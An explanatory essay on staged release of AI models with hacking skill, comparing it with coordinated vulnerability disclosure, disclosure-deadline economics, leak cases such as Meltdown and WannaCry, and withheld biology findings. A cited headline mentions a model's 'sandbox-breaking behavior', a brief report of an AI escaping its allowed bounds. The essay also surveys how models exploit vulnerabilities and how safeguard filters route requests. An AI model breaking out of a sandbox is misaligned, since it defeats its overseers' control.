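# Staged release of dangerous capabilities: the case for waiting until the recipient is ready, and what happened when it was tried

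## What is a staged release, and what does it mean for a recipient to be ready?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave access only to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no interest in using them safely, and that maintainers needed to repair their code first. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that in outside tests the model solved 73% of the expert-level hacking exercises of the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. No model could solve these exercises a year earlier.

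A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the makers never intended, such as crash a machine or take control of it. An exploit is a working method of abusing the flaw, and a patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Defenders are the people and organisations that find, fix or block vulnerabilities.

Anthropic chose a staged release, in which the developer makes a capability available in steps, with time between them. The steps can differ by group of users, by strength or by form of access. Immediate release gives everyone the capability at once, and full withholding gives it to nobody outside the developer. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) compares the three options for models with hacking skill. Immediate release raises attackers and defenders to the new level at the same time, and full withholding leaves both at the old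 one. Releasing to defenders first is the only option that creates a gap between them, and the defenders' head start is how long that gap lasts.

The line between staging a release and withholding a model can be blurry. Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted users to have models of that class at scale. It was therefore staging the release of a level of capability rather than a particular model. In June it released a later model, with more restrictions, to the public. This was a general release, meaning that anyone could use the model, with some protections in place as usual.

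Software security had a similar practice long before AI companies did. A researcher who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to those who can fix it, then publishes it after a patch is released or a deadline passes. This is called coordinated disclosure (formerly "responsible disclosure"), and the agreed period of secrecy is the embargo. Landolt and colleagues say the embargo normally lasts 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Anthropic's case differs in that it held back a general tool for finding flaws rather than information about one flaw.

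### What a developer can stage

The most obvious thing to vary in a staged release is who gets access. Anthropic later extended its programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Since October 2026, security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access.

A developer can also hold back the stronger versions. In 2019 OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour). In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) hoped the delay would give researchers time to work against misuse and the public time to become a little warier of what it reads.

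Safeguards are measures that stop a released model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters on requests and monitoring of accounts. A developer can release the same model with two different sets of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an example from November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone may use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is for approved organisations, share the same underlying model. If a Fable user asks for an exploit, a filter blocks the request and an older model, Opus 4.8, responds instead. Mythos users have vetted access, meaning that the developer has checked their identity and purpose and applies fewer safeguards.

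Finally, releases differ in the form of access. In the most restricted form, users receive only a finished product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers of the company's code-scanning service get a list of vulnerabilities and suggested patches from Mythos 5 but cannot ask the model for anything else. A less restricted form is an interface through which users type requests or connect their own programs. The least restricted form is open weights, where the developer publishes the model's parameters and can no longer withdraw the model or enforce safeguards on it.

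These variables do not have to change together. Anthropic was able to admit a much larger group to the scanning service because it gave that group much less.

### The gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the release options in a line of six levels, drawn from systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Solaiman wrote it at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

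| Level | What outsiders get | An example from the period |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Versions or parts in succession | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app that runs on the developer's servers | ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | A connection for the user's own programs, sometimes with further training | GPT-3 |
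| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Outsiders can audit and study a system more thoroughly when its release is more open, but the developer has less control over misuse. A more closed release concentrates power in the few organisations that can afford to build such systems. Solaiman treats both problems as real and does not name a best level of openness.

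"Gradual or staged" fits a little awkwardly in the list, because the other five are states a system can be in, while staging is a way of moving between states. Solaiman notes, for instance, that GPT-2 had become downloadable by the time she wrote. The gradient is perhaps most useful for describing the states a staged release passes through.

A step's position on the gradient only partly determines who can do what with a model. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish what is available from what people can actually use. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it on one's own machines took at least eight specialised processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. Meanwhile, people with no technical skill can use a closed model through a chat window, including some who mean harm.

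### Structured access, and which steps a developer can take back

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, starts from the fact that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can apply. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane calls this structured access, and it needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, either through the software itself or through procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own copy. Use controls are worth little without them, because a user who has the weights can train away the model's refusals. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that did this to a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

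Shevlane argues that publishing a file without its dangerous part rarely works, because the dangerous know-how is hard to separate from the rest. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot. He has a similar objection to releasing smaller versions of a model first. The small versions of GPT-2 were also worse at harmless tasks, and nothing prevented people from modifying them, so he does not count GPT-2 as structured access.

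Whether a developer releases a model as a file or as a hosted tool also determines which steps it can reverse. A developer that hosts a model can watch how people use it, slow them down, tighten the safeguards, close accounts or retire the model. Toh and Jain point out that it loses all of these powers over a copy that someone has downloaded. Limiting downloads to approved people gives only partial protection, since recipients can pass the file on. Solaiman reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through its own servers, and that the weights leaked twelve days later.

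A company that hosts a model can cut off access to it. According to the news site Red Hot Cyber, Anthropic suspended its partners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. It later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, after the US government approved this and lifted its export controls on the model.

Even so, access is only partly reversible. Closing an account prevents further use but doesn't recover what the user already has. A user who has found a vulnerability and written an exploit keeps both, and a rival that has saved the model's answers can still train its own model on them.

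### Four ways of not being ready

The recipient is whoever gets the capability at a given step, such as a partner organisation, a profession or the public. Readiness is the set of conditions that must be met before the release. People who call a recipient "not ready" can have different conditions in mind, and waiting alone helps with only some of them.

People who say a recipient is not ready often mean that it cannot yet defend itself. Landolt and colleagues describe the two races that follow from a new vulnerability. An attacker has to discover it, build an exploit and strike. A defender has to discover it, build and test a patch, ship it, and wait for the owners of affected machines to install it, which can be slow and costly. So the condition for release is that the important patches exist and most machines have them. Waiting does help here, provided that somebody uses the time for patching.

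The adaptation buffer is the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. It ends when competitors catch up, whatever the first developer does. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites the UK institute's finding that two Chinese models performed similarly on cyber tasks to US models from four to seven months earlier. If the buffer is roughly that long, a two-year repair programme will not finish before it ends.

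The developer may also be unable to trust the recipient. Waiting does not solve this problem, because a criminal could still misuse the model a year later. The developer has to check who is asking and what they want the capability for. Shevlane mentions a precedent in biology, where laboratories that print DNA to order need to screen the orders because the same service could supply someone who is building a weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI now vet security teams, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders may use the best tools. But when a developer vets an organisation at the time it applies, the developer learns little about what a careless or dishonest employee may do with the login afterwards.

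That gap is a reason to care about supervision, which even an entirely honest recipient may be unable to allow. Some misuse looks innocent in any single request and becomes visible only across many. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that, for this reason, the company by default keeps prompts and responses from its strongest models for at least 30 days. A bank or a hospital may have promised its clients that no supplier will store their data. Such a customer is trustworthy but still not ready in this sense, and needs a technical arrangement that allows supervision. Anthropic is preparing one in which the records stay on servers the customer controls while automated monitoring runs over them, and in the meantime it exempts some eligible customers from retention. This kind of supervision is impossible with open weights, because the developer can't see the prompts or responses.

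Finally, the developer may be the one with work to finish. Anthropic said in April 2026 that before any wider release it had to build safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would try them first on a less capable model. Recipients can do nothing to shorten this wait. It depends on how well the safeguards perform in tests, both at blocking harmful requests and at letting legitimate ones through. Help Net Security reports that, by Anthropic's count, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than the previous version, with safeguards the company calls equally robust. Customers can easily notice the drop in blocked requests, but it is much harder for an outsider to check whether the safeguards are equally robust.

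Public explanations tend to mix these meanings. In June 2026 the trade news site CyberScoop reported together that three security bodies thought organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers with AI, and that Anthropic was keeping its Mythos-class models from the public because it lacked sufficient safeguards. Defenders' readiness and sufficient safeguards are separate conditions, and a developer can meet one without the other. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release on 9 June, two months after the defenders' programme began, because it considered its filters good enough to block dangerous cyber work. That decision did not require the world's software to be patched by then. Patching may not be needed as long as the filters work, but it will matter again immediately if they fail.

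Some people receive nothing at any stage of a release but still bear the harm. Solaiman and Bommasani's list of stakeholders in a release includes users, regulators and members of society affected by the outputs. A patient whose hospital loses its records in an attack has no account to vet or supervise, and cannot patch the hospital's computers. In the model of Landolt and colleagues, the damage from an exploit falls only as the share of patched machines rises, so a well-prepared software company protects that patient only once its patches are installed at the hospital. Arguing for waiting because "the recipient is not ready" can therefore be misleading. Apple and Microsoft, which received Mythos Preview in April 2026, were presumably among the best-prepared organisations, while the parties least able to cope were the owners of unpatched machines and the people who depend on those machines.

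## What has telling software vendors first achieved?

People who find vulnerabilities have disagreed since 1988 about whether to tell the vendor or everybody. That year the Morris worm disabled a sizeable share of the computers then on the internet, and the US defence research agency DARPA responded by funding a coordination centre, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC took reports in private, passed them to the vendor and published an advisory once a fix existed. It set vendors no deadline for fixes, and many researchers came to believe that vendors were using the secrecy to leave flaws unfixed. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where subscribers published flaws in full, often with a working exploit attached.

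Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that attackers might already know about a flaw, that administrators who knew about it could at least switch off the affected feature, and that publicity would shame the vendor into fixing it. Opponents replied that most attackers couldn't find flaws themselves and relied on others to publish them. In 2001, after worms such as Code Red had spread that summer, Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre called the practice "information anarchy". The two sides were partly talking about different attackers, since supporters had skilled ones in mind and opponents unskilled ones.

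Fixed deadlines were the compromise. In October 2000, CERT/CC began publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. In 2014, Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in any company's software and gives the vendor 90 days before publishing them. According to Google Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed.

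Project Zero has changed its rules several times since. After publishing details of flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time, it conceded a 14-day grace period to vendors that had already scheduled a patch, MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reports. In one earlier case, the deadline had fallen two days before a vendor's regular monthly update. In 2020, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*, the team began withholding details for the full 90 days even when a fix arrived early. It hoped vendors would ship patches sooner so that users had longer to install them. Project Zero saw no significant change in how fast vendors worked, and in 2021 it moved to the present "90+30" rule, which gives users 30 days after a patch is released to install it.

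The team set the original deadline to make vendors write patches, but these revisions are mostly about getting the patches onto people's machines.

### A disclosure from start to finish

The researcher first sends the vendor a technical description of the flaw and the date on which that description will become public. Project Zero sends this only to whoever has to write the fix. Since July 2025 it has also announced the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of sending a report. Willis (2025), who announced this trial for the team, describes it as a way to alert people without showing attackers how to exploit the flaw.

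The vendor then has to reproduce the flaw, assess its severity, and write, test and ship a patch. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if the vendor ships the patch within 90 days, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so a flaw patched on day 47 is published on day 77. A vendor that misses day 90 can get a grace period if it has committed to a patch date within the next 14 days. Otherwise Project Zero publishes on day 90 without a patch, or immediately if the vendor says it will never fix the flaw. When attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days.

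For the flaws its models find, Anthropic follows a similar convention, which it describes as 90 days from discovery, or around 45 days from the patch if that comes earlier.

A vendor may release a patch long before users can install it. Willis calls this the "upstream" gap, which comes before the familiar "patch gap", when an update is available but the user has not yet installed it. For instance, a company that makes graphics chips may fix its driver and give the new version to phone makers, but phone owners can't install the fix until the phone makers build it into their own updates. The early announcements are meant to tell companies like the phone makers that a fix is coming, which they might not otherwise know.

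### Why the best deadline is neither zero nor unlimited

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats the deadline as a way for a public body such as CERT/CC to influence a vendor. A vendor can produce a patch quickly at high cost, by taking engineers off other work, or slowly and cheaply. Each day of delay leaves users exposed to attack, but the vendor bears only part of their losses, through harm to its reputation and future sales.

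In simplified notation, let *t* be the day on which the vendor ships the patch and *T* the day on which the coordinator will publish. *C(t)* is the cost of having a patch ready by day *t*, which falls as *t* grows. *L(t, T)* is the users' expected loss. It rises with *t*, because attackers have longer to find the flaw on their own, and it rises faster once *t* is later than *T*, because by then anyone can read about the flaw. The vendor takes account of a share *λ* of this loss, somewhere between 0 and 1, and chooses *t* to minimise

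*C(t) + λ L(t, T)*

The coordinator chooses *T*, knowing how the vendor will react, to minimise the cost to everybody:

*C(t) + L(t, T)*

With no deadline, a vendor delays its patch until one more day would save as much in engineering as it adds to the vendor's share, *λ*, of the losses, or −*C′(t)* = *λ* ∂*L*/∂*t*. The best time for society is when −*C′(t)* = ∂*L*/∂*t*, which includes the whole loss. Since *λ* is less than 1, the vendor patches too late.

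Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patch by day *t* costs $3.6 million/*t*, which is $60,000 for a patch in 60 days and $30,000 for one in 120. Until the patch arrives, users lose an expected $1,000 a day before publication and $9,000 a day after it. The vendor counts a quarter of their losses as its own.

| When the coordinator publishes | When the vendor patches | Cost of the patch | Users' losses | Total |
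|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Day 40 | $90,000 | $360,000 | $450,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 40 | $90,000 | $120,000 | $210,000 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| Only after a patch | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |

Publishing at once gets the fastest patch but the worst result, because every attacker knows about the flaw for the forty days before it is patched. If the vendor meets a 60-day deadline, it pays $75,000, which covers the patch and a quarter of the users' losses. If it ignored the deadline and patched on day 120 as before, it would pay $180,000. So it patches on day 60, and the coordinator never has to publish an unpatched flaw.

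The best deadline in the example depends on the numbers chosen, and gets shorter if patches become cheaper to produce or if attackers become more likely to find the flaw unaided. A real coordinator knows neither quantity precisely, and the same 90-day deadline has to cover both a small image library and a computer processor. The model is a good argument for having some deadline, but it gives little support to any particular one.

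The patch itself can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the vendor fixed. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a vendor that reveals a flaw by releasing an update, users who decide whether installing it is worth the trouble, and a hacker who can also search for flaws independently. In this model, disclosure is the best policy only when searching is easy for the hacker. If it is hard, the hacker might never have found the flaw, and the update reveals it while some users remain unprotected. Landolt and colleagues start their own model of AI release from this result. They argue that AI is making the search so easy that attackers will find flaws whether or not anyone discloses them. That removes one objection to disclosure, but it also means that careful timing protects users less than it used to.

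### Do deadlines speed up patching?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora and three co-authors, 2010) uses data from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that then ran Bugtraq. It estimates that disclosure raises the chance of a vendor releasing its patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones. Because the study measures what happens after a flaw becomes public, it is good evidence that vendors respond to publicity, but weaker evidence about how they respond to a deadline they expect to meet.

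By Project Zero's own count, it had made 2,131 reports with a 90-day deadline by July 2025 and had published 95 of them before users had a patch, so vendors met the deadline in 95.5% of cases. It also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, found that the average time to a fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 54 for 2020 and 52 for 2021. Over the three years, Linux took 25 days on average and Microsoft 83, which Schoen attributes partly to Microsoft's monthly update schedule.

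Vendors with a history of six-month delays met almost all of the deadlines, so the deadlines very likely had some effect, but it is less clear how much. Project Zero has no comparison group, and vendors got better at handling security reports in general over the same years. Schoen warns that the samples are small, that changes in what the researchers chose to examine could shift the averages, and that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports differently because they know the team will publish. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors have moved its reports ahead of others that carry no deadline, and to that extent the deadlines sped up some fixes by delaying others.

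The improvement seems to have levelled off. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list that the team updates weekly, had 57 closed reports from 2026 as of 3 November. The time to a fix averaged 48 days, with a median of 42, compared with an average of 52 in 2021. These figures slightly understate how long vendors take, because they exclude reports that are still open. Six more reports had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products. For 46 of the 57 closed reports, the date when the first user's device received protection is listed as "Unknown".

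### Does finding flaws make software safer at all?

All this assumes that finding and fixing a flaw leaves users better off, which Eric Rescorla questioned in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). If a program contains a very large number of flaws, he argued, removing one barely changes an attacker's chance of finding another. Fixing a flaw helps mainly if an attacker would otherwise have found that same flaw. But the announcement reaches attackers straight away, and many users install the patch late or never. Rescorla checked public vulnerability records to see whether the rate of discovery falls as a program ages, which should happen if researchers are using up the supply of flaws, and found no clear sign that it does.

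In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found a more encouraging result for OpenBSD, an operating system developed with unusual care. Over seven and a half years, the rate at which people reported flaws in its original code fell. This is compatible with Rescorla's doubt about most other software, where developers constantly add new code, and new flaws with it.

Rescorla's argument depends on how often two people find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of exploits in 2017 and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. In the same year Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using public records for browsers and phones, put the figure at 15 to 20%. The collections differ, and neither is a random sample. The argument is much stronger at 5.7% than at 20%,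 because at the lower rate most secret flaws would have stayed secret for years. Project Zero gives no figure. It says it can't know for sure when an attacker had already found a flaw it reports, but that this happens regularly enough to influence its disclosure policy.

AI makes rediscovery more likely, because many people can now search the same code with similar models. It also slightly weakens Rescorla's assumption that the supply of flaws is endless, at least for a single program whose maintainers can search all of it. But his argument still applies to people who do not install patches, because for them a flaw that has been found and fixed is worse than one nobody has discovered.

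### Four failures

Landolt and colleagues list three conditions under which private reporting protects users: attackers don't already know about the flaw, the vendor patches it before anyone else finds it, and installing the patch takes less time than turning it into an exploit. Four well-known cases show how these conditions fail, and also that the people who know about the flaw have to keep it secret.

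In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. An attacker could have used it to send people to false copies of sites they trusted. Kaminsky told a small group of vendors, who met at Microsoft in March and kept the flaw secret until they released their patches together on 8 July. He then asked other researchers not to speculate in public until his conference talk on 6 August, to give internet providers and companies time to update their servers. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a researcher outside the group, published a nearly correct guess. The security firm Matasano, which knew the details, then posted an explanation, apparently by accident, and removed it too late. Code for exploiting the flaw was public within days.

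The vendors in this case were ready in every sense because they were few, competent and discreet. But the server operators also needed silence from thousands of experts who had not agreed to stay quiet and could see that an unusual patch had just come out. That silence lasted thirteen days instead of twenty-nine.

Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws in computer processors, raised the question of who should be told early. Researchers, including some at Project Zero, reported them to the chip makers in mid-2017. The fixes involved processor makers, operating system developers and cloud providers, and Project Zero extended its deadline to 216 days, the longest exception on its list. The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed urgent, unexplained changes to Linux's public code. The news site The Register published a story on 2 January, and the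 companies announced the flaws the next day.

By then Intel had warned some large customers, reportedly including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. It had not warned the US government, and officials at the Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from public reports. Several smaller cloud providers and the developers of OpenBSD also found out when the public did, so they could start work no earlier than attackers could. Some of them were capable of using a head start but didn't get one, because who was warned depended on commercial relationships at least as much as on need.

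Project Zero's objections to embargoes that include third parties apply closely to this case. It says that such embargoes bring more leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about whom to include, and by default it refuses requests to share reports with affected organisations. But organisations outside the embargo then can't prepare. The announcements that Willis introduced in 2025 are meant to reduce this problem by telling everyone that a fix is coming without revealing the flaw.

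Since 2008 Microsoft has used the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to give security companies technical details of flaws shortly before the patches come out, so that their products can recognise attacks from the first day. In March 2012 exploit code for a Windows flaw appeared on a Chinese website within days of the patch, containing material that matched what Microsoft had sent its partners. Microsoft later expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech, from the program for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

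In July 2025 attackers broke into organisations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The first attempts Microsoft identified date from 7 July, a day before the first patches, and MAPP partners had received details of the flaws over the preceding two weeks. Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked them. No leak has been publicly proven, and the attackers could have found the flaws another way, since a researcher had demonstrated an attack at a contest in May. Microsoft nevertheless restricted what it gives some Chinese companies in the programme and stopped sending them sample exploit code.

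The recipients here were specialists with a legitimate use for the information, and Microsoft had checked them and put them under contract, but that may not be enough to prevent leaks. Since 2021 Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their own products to the government within 48 hours, and critics of MAPP worry that the state can obtain what a Chinese partner knows. A firm can be honest with Microsoft and still be unable to promise secrecy. Of the four cases, this is the closest to the vetted access that AI companies now offer.

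On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the WannaCry attack would later exploit. The patch worked, and nobody broke an embargo on it. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit for the same flaw that it had obtained from the US National Security Agency. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, attackers used the exploit in a worm that encrypted files on some 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment.

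The British health service was among the worst affected. The UK's National Audit Office reported later that year that the attack had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts and related bodies, and that the health service had cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The service's digital agency had told organisations in March and April to install the patch, but the infected machines either ran versions of Windows that were too old to receive it or had not been updated. Hospitals have understandable reasons for this, since an update can break a scanner that doctors need the same day, but it meant that the two-month head start did not help them. A longer embargo before March would not have helped either, because these organisations needed staff, money and replacement equipment, which a disclosure policy does not provide.

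### How long a patch now stays ahead of an exploit

The third of these protections, the time an attacker needs to turn a patch into an exploit, was already shrinking before AI models could do the work. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues built a conventional program that derived exploits from patches for five Microsoft products, often in minutes. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that attackers exploited flaws an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023. Language models were still poor at this work in 2023, so they can have caused little of that fall.

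Since then AI has made the skill more widely available. Richard Fang and colleagues (2024) gave the language model GPT-4 fifteen known vulnerabilities and standard tools. It exploited 87% of them when given the public description of each flaw, and 7% without it. The sample is small, but the difference suggests how much publication helped an automated attacker that could not yet find flaws on its own. Models have since become much better at finding flaws. Landolt and colleagues, relying on earlier work, write that the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Anthropic said in May 2026 that models of the Mythos class "significantly shrink" the time and cost of finding and exploiting flaws, but gave no figure.

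"Hours" is best read as what a capable model can do with a suitable flaw when someone competent sets it up, not as an average for real attacks. Mandiant's five-day figure covers only flaws that were attacked, and most flaws never are. There is still no good public measurement of how much of the recent change in real attacks is due to AI.

Defenders are slow enough that the exact time it takes to write an exploit may not matter much. Anthropic reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and some volunteer maintainers have asked the company to send reports more slowly. Users then have to install the patch, which WannaCry's victims had not done after two months. A user who installs a patch after a week is exposed for most of that week, whether the exploit took a day or an hour to write.

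This makes Project Zero's practice of withholding technical details for 30 days after a patch less effective. The delay slows down people who cannot work out the details from the patch themselves, and a capable model could do that analysis for them. Project Zero has never claimed that the delay stops skilled attackers, who study patches and, in its words, "quickly establish the full details".

The problem is worst for open-source software, because the corrected code is often public before users can install it. In Schoen's data for 2019 to 2021, fixes to WebKit, Apple's browser engine, were public for an average of 61 days before the fixed version reached users, compared with 25 days for Chrome and 21 for Firefox. Firefox's developers hold back security fixes from the public code until close to the release. When an attacker can understand a fix within hours, this delay preserves more of the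 head start than publishing the fix and keeping quiet about it.

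## Have scientists held back findings until a countermeasure existed?

A software vendor can usually write a patch within weeks or months, so a disclosure deadline can be short. Scientists who agree to withhold a dangerous finding until a countermeasure exists don't know how long they will have to wait, because an antitoxin or a vaccine may take years and nobody can predict how many. Few have tried it, and Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, knew of no life science paper before that year that had left out data for security reasons.

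### The botulinum toxin of 2013

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is among the most poisonous substances known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxin in case someone uses it as a weapon. In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type, the first in over forty years, in a sample from a baby with botulism. The team found that the available antitoxins did not neutralise it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to put a new gene's sequence in a public database. It let the team withhold this one at Arnon's request, because the sequence might help someone make the toxin before there was a treatment.

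The microbiologist David Relman, whom the editors had consulted, wrote in a commentary that release should wait until someone had created an antitoxin, shown that it worked and deployed it. Smithsonian Magazine's *There's a New Breed of Botulism, And We Don't Have a Cure* quotes the commentary.

Meeting that condition required the bacteria, which Arnon's team also kept to itself. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), which draws on internal emails, reports that the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011. In May 2012, officials from several agencies asked again in person because they wanted to test existing treatments against it. The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

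Researchers outside government also failed to get access. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for the sequence, and says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel argued that even part of the sequence would have helped other laboratories diagnose patients. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for thirty years at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to the journal that without access to the materials, other laboratories could not judge whether this toxin was new.

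When CDC scientists finally tested the antitoxin already in the national stockpile, it protected mice, and experiments on nerve cells gave the same result, according to NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). The toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types, and existing antibodies recognised it. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, that the California team had used an older antitoxin made for the military. She guessed that it was less potent than the product the CDC tested.

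Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, once they knew of the CDC's early results. The CDC had received the strain eleven months earlier, about two years after first requesting it. The condition for release may well have been met before the original papers came out, but only someone with the strain could have discovered this, and the one team that had it believed it already knew the answer.

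The episode looks like a false alarm that did little harm, but if the alarm had been justified, laboratories able to develop a new antitoxin would have started more than two years late. Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue similarly in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that secrecy sharply reduced the number of groups that could work on the countermeasure that publication was supposed to wait for. Withholding the sequence from the general public did much less harm than withholding the strain from specialists.

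The editors later said they had expected Arnon to share his material with reputable scientists. They published on that expectation but had no arrangement to ensure it. Their editorial said that a government committee had approved the papers. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, replied for the US health department that officials had never seen the manuscripts and had not recommended withholding the sequence. In effect, the discoverers alone decided who was ready. The California department said it had chosen to proceed carefully because it rarely handled such agents and there was no immediate threat.

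Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the government's biosecurity advisory board, still thought the journal had been right to publish the warning without the sequence, but he would have shared it confidentially with qualified laboratories. He suggested that a third party with no stake in the research could hold such data, or that secrecy could end on a fixed date, as it does in software disclosure. Without access to the original sequence, other scientists had to sequence the strain again.

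### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which Keim had chaired, had faced a harder case two years earlier. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few hundred people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

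The US government asked the NSABB for advice, although the board had no legal power over publication. In late 2011 it recommended publishing both papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the aim was to warn the world that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, without enabling anyone to make one. Approved researchers would still get the details, much as some AI companies now give vetted biologists access they deny to others.

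A way of getting the details to the right people had to be ready, and *Science* said its decision would depend heavily on the government producing a plan for this. The board's account mentions no vaccine or date after which everyone could read them.

In January 2012, about forty flu researchers agreed to stop experiments of this kind for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. When they ended it, they said work should restart only in countries that had decided on the conditions for doing it safely. This was also a wait for readiness, but for laboratory rules rather than a treatment.

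In February the two groups presented further data at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, and the participants called for full publication. The NSABB reviewed revised manuscripts at the end of March and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

The majority no longer thought the papers would enable anyone to do serious harm in the near term. It also thought the findings could help health authorities recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and worried that American secrecy would damage the international cooperation that flu surveillance depends on. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could be used directly to do harm. They also doubted that health authorities could use it to protect people soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly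 transmissible flu virus before it had spread.

The board also reversed its position for a more practical reason. Casadevall and colleagues, some of whom had served on the board, write that it learned before the vote that redaction was not feasible. Because of export controls and other factors, the authors had to publish everything or nothing. US export rules largely exempt openly published research, so any part of a paper that was held back could be difficult to send to colleagues abroad. Ken Berns, a board member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for forwarding the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

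The 12-to-6 vote is therefore weaker evidence that members favored openness than it might appear. Some who voted for publication may still have preferred redaction but seen no practical way to get it.

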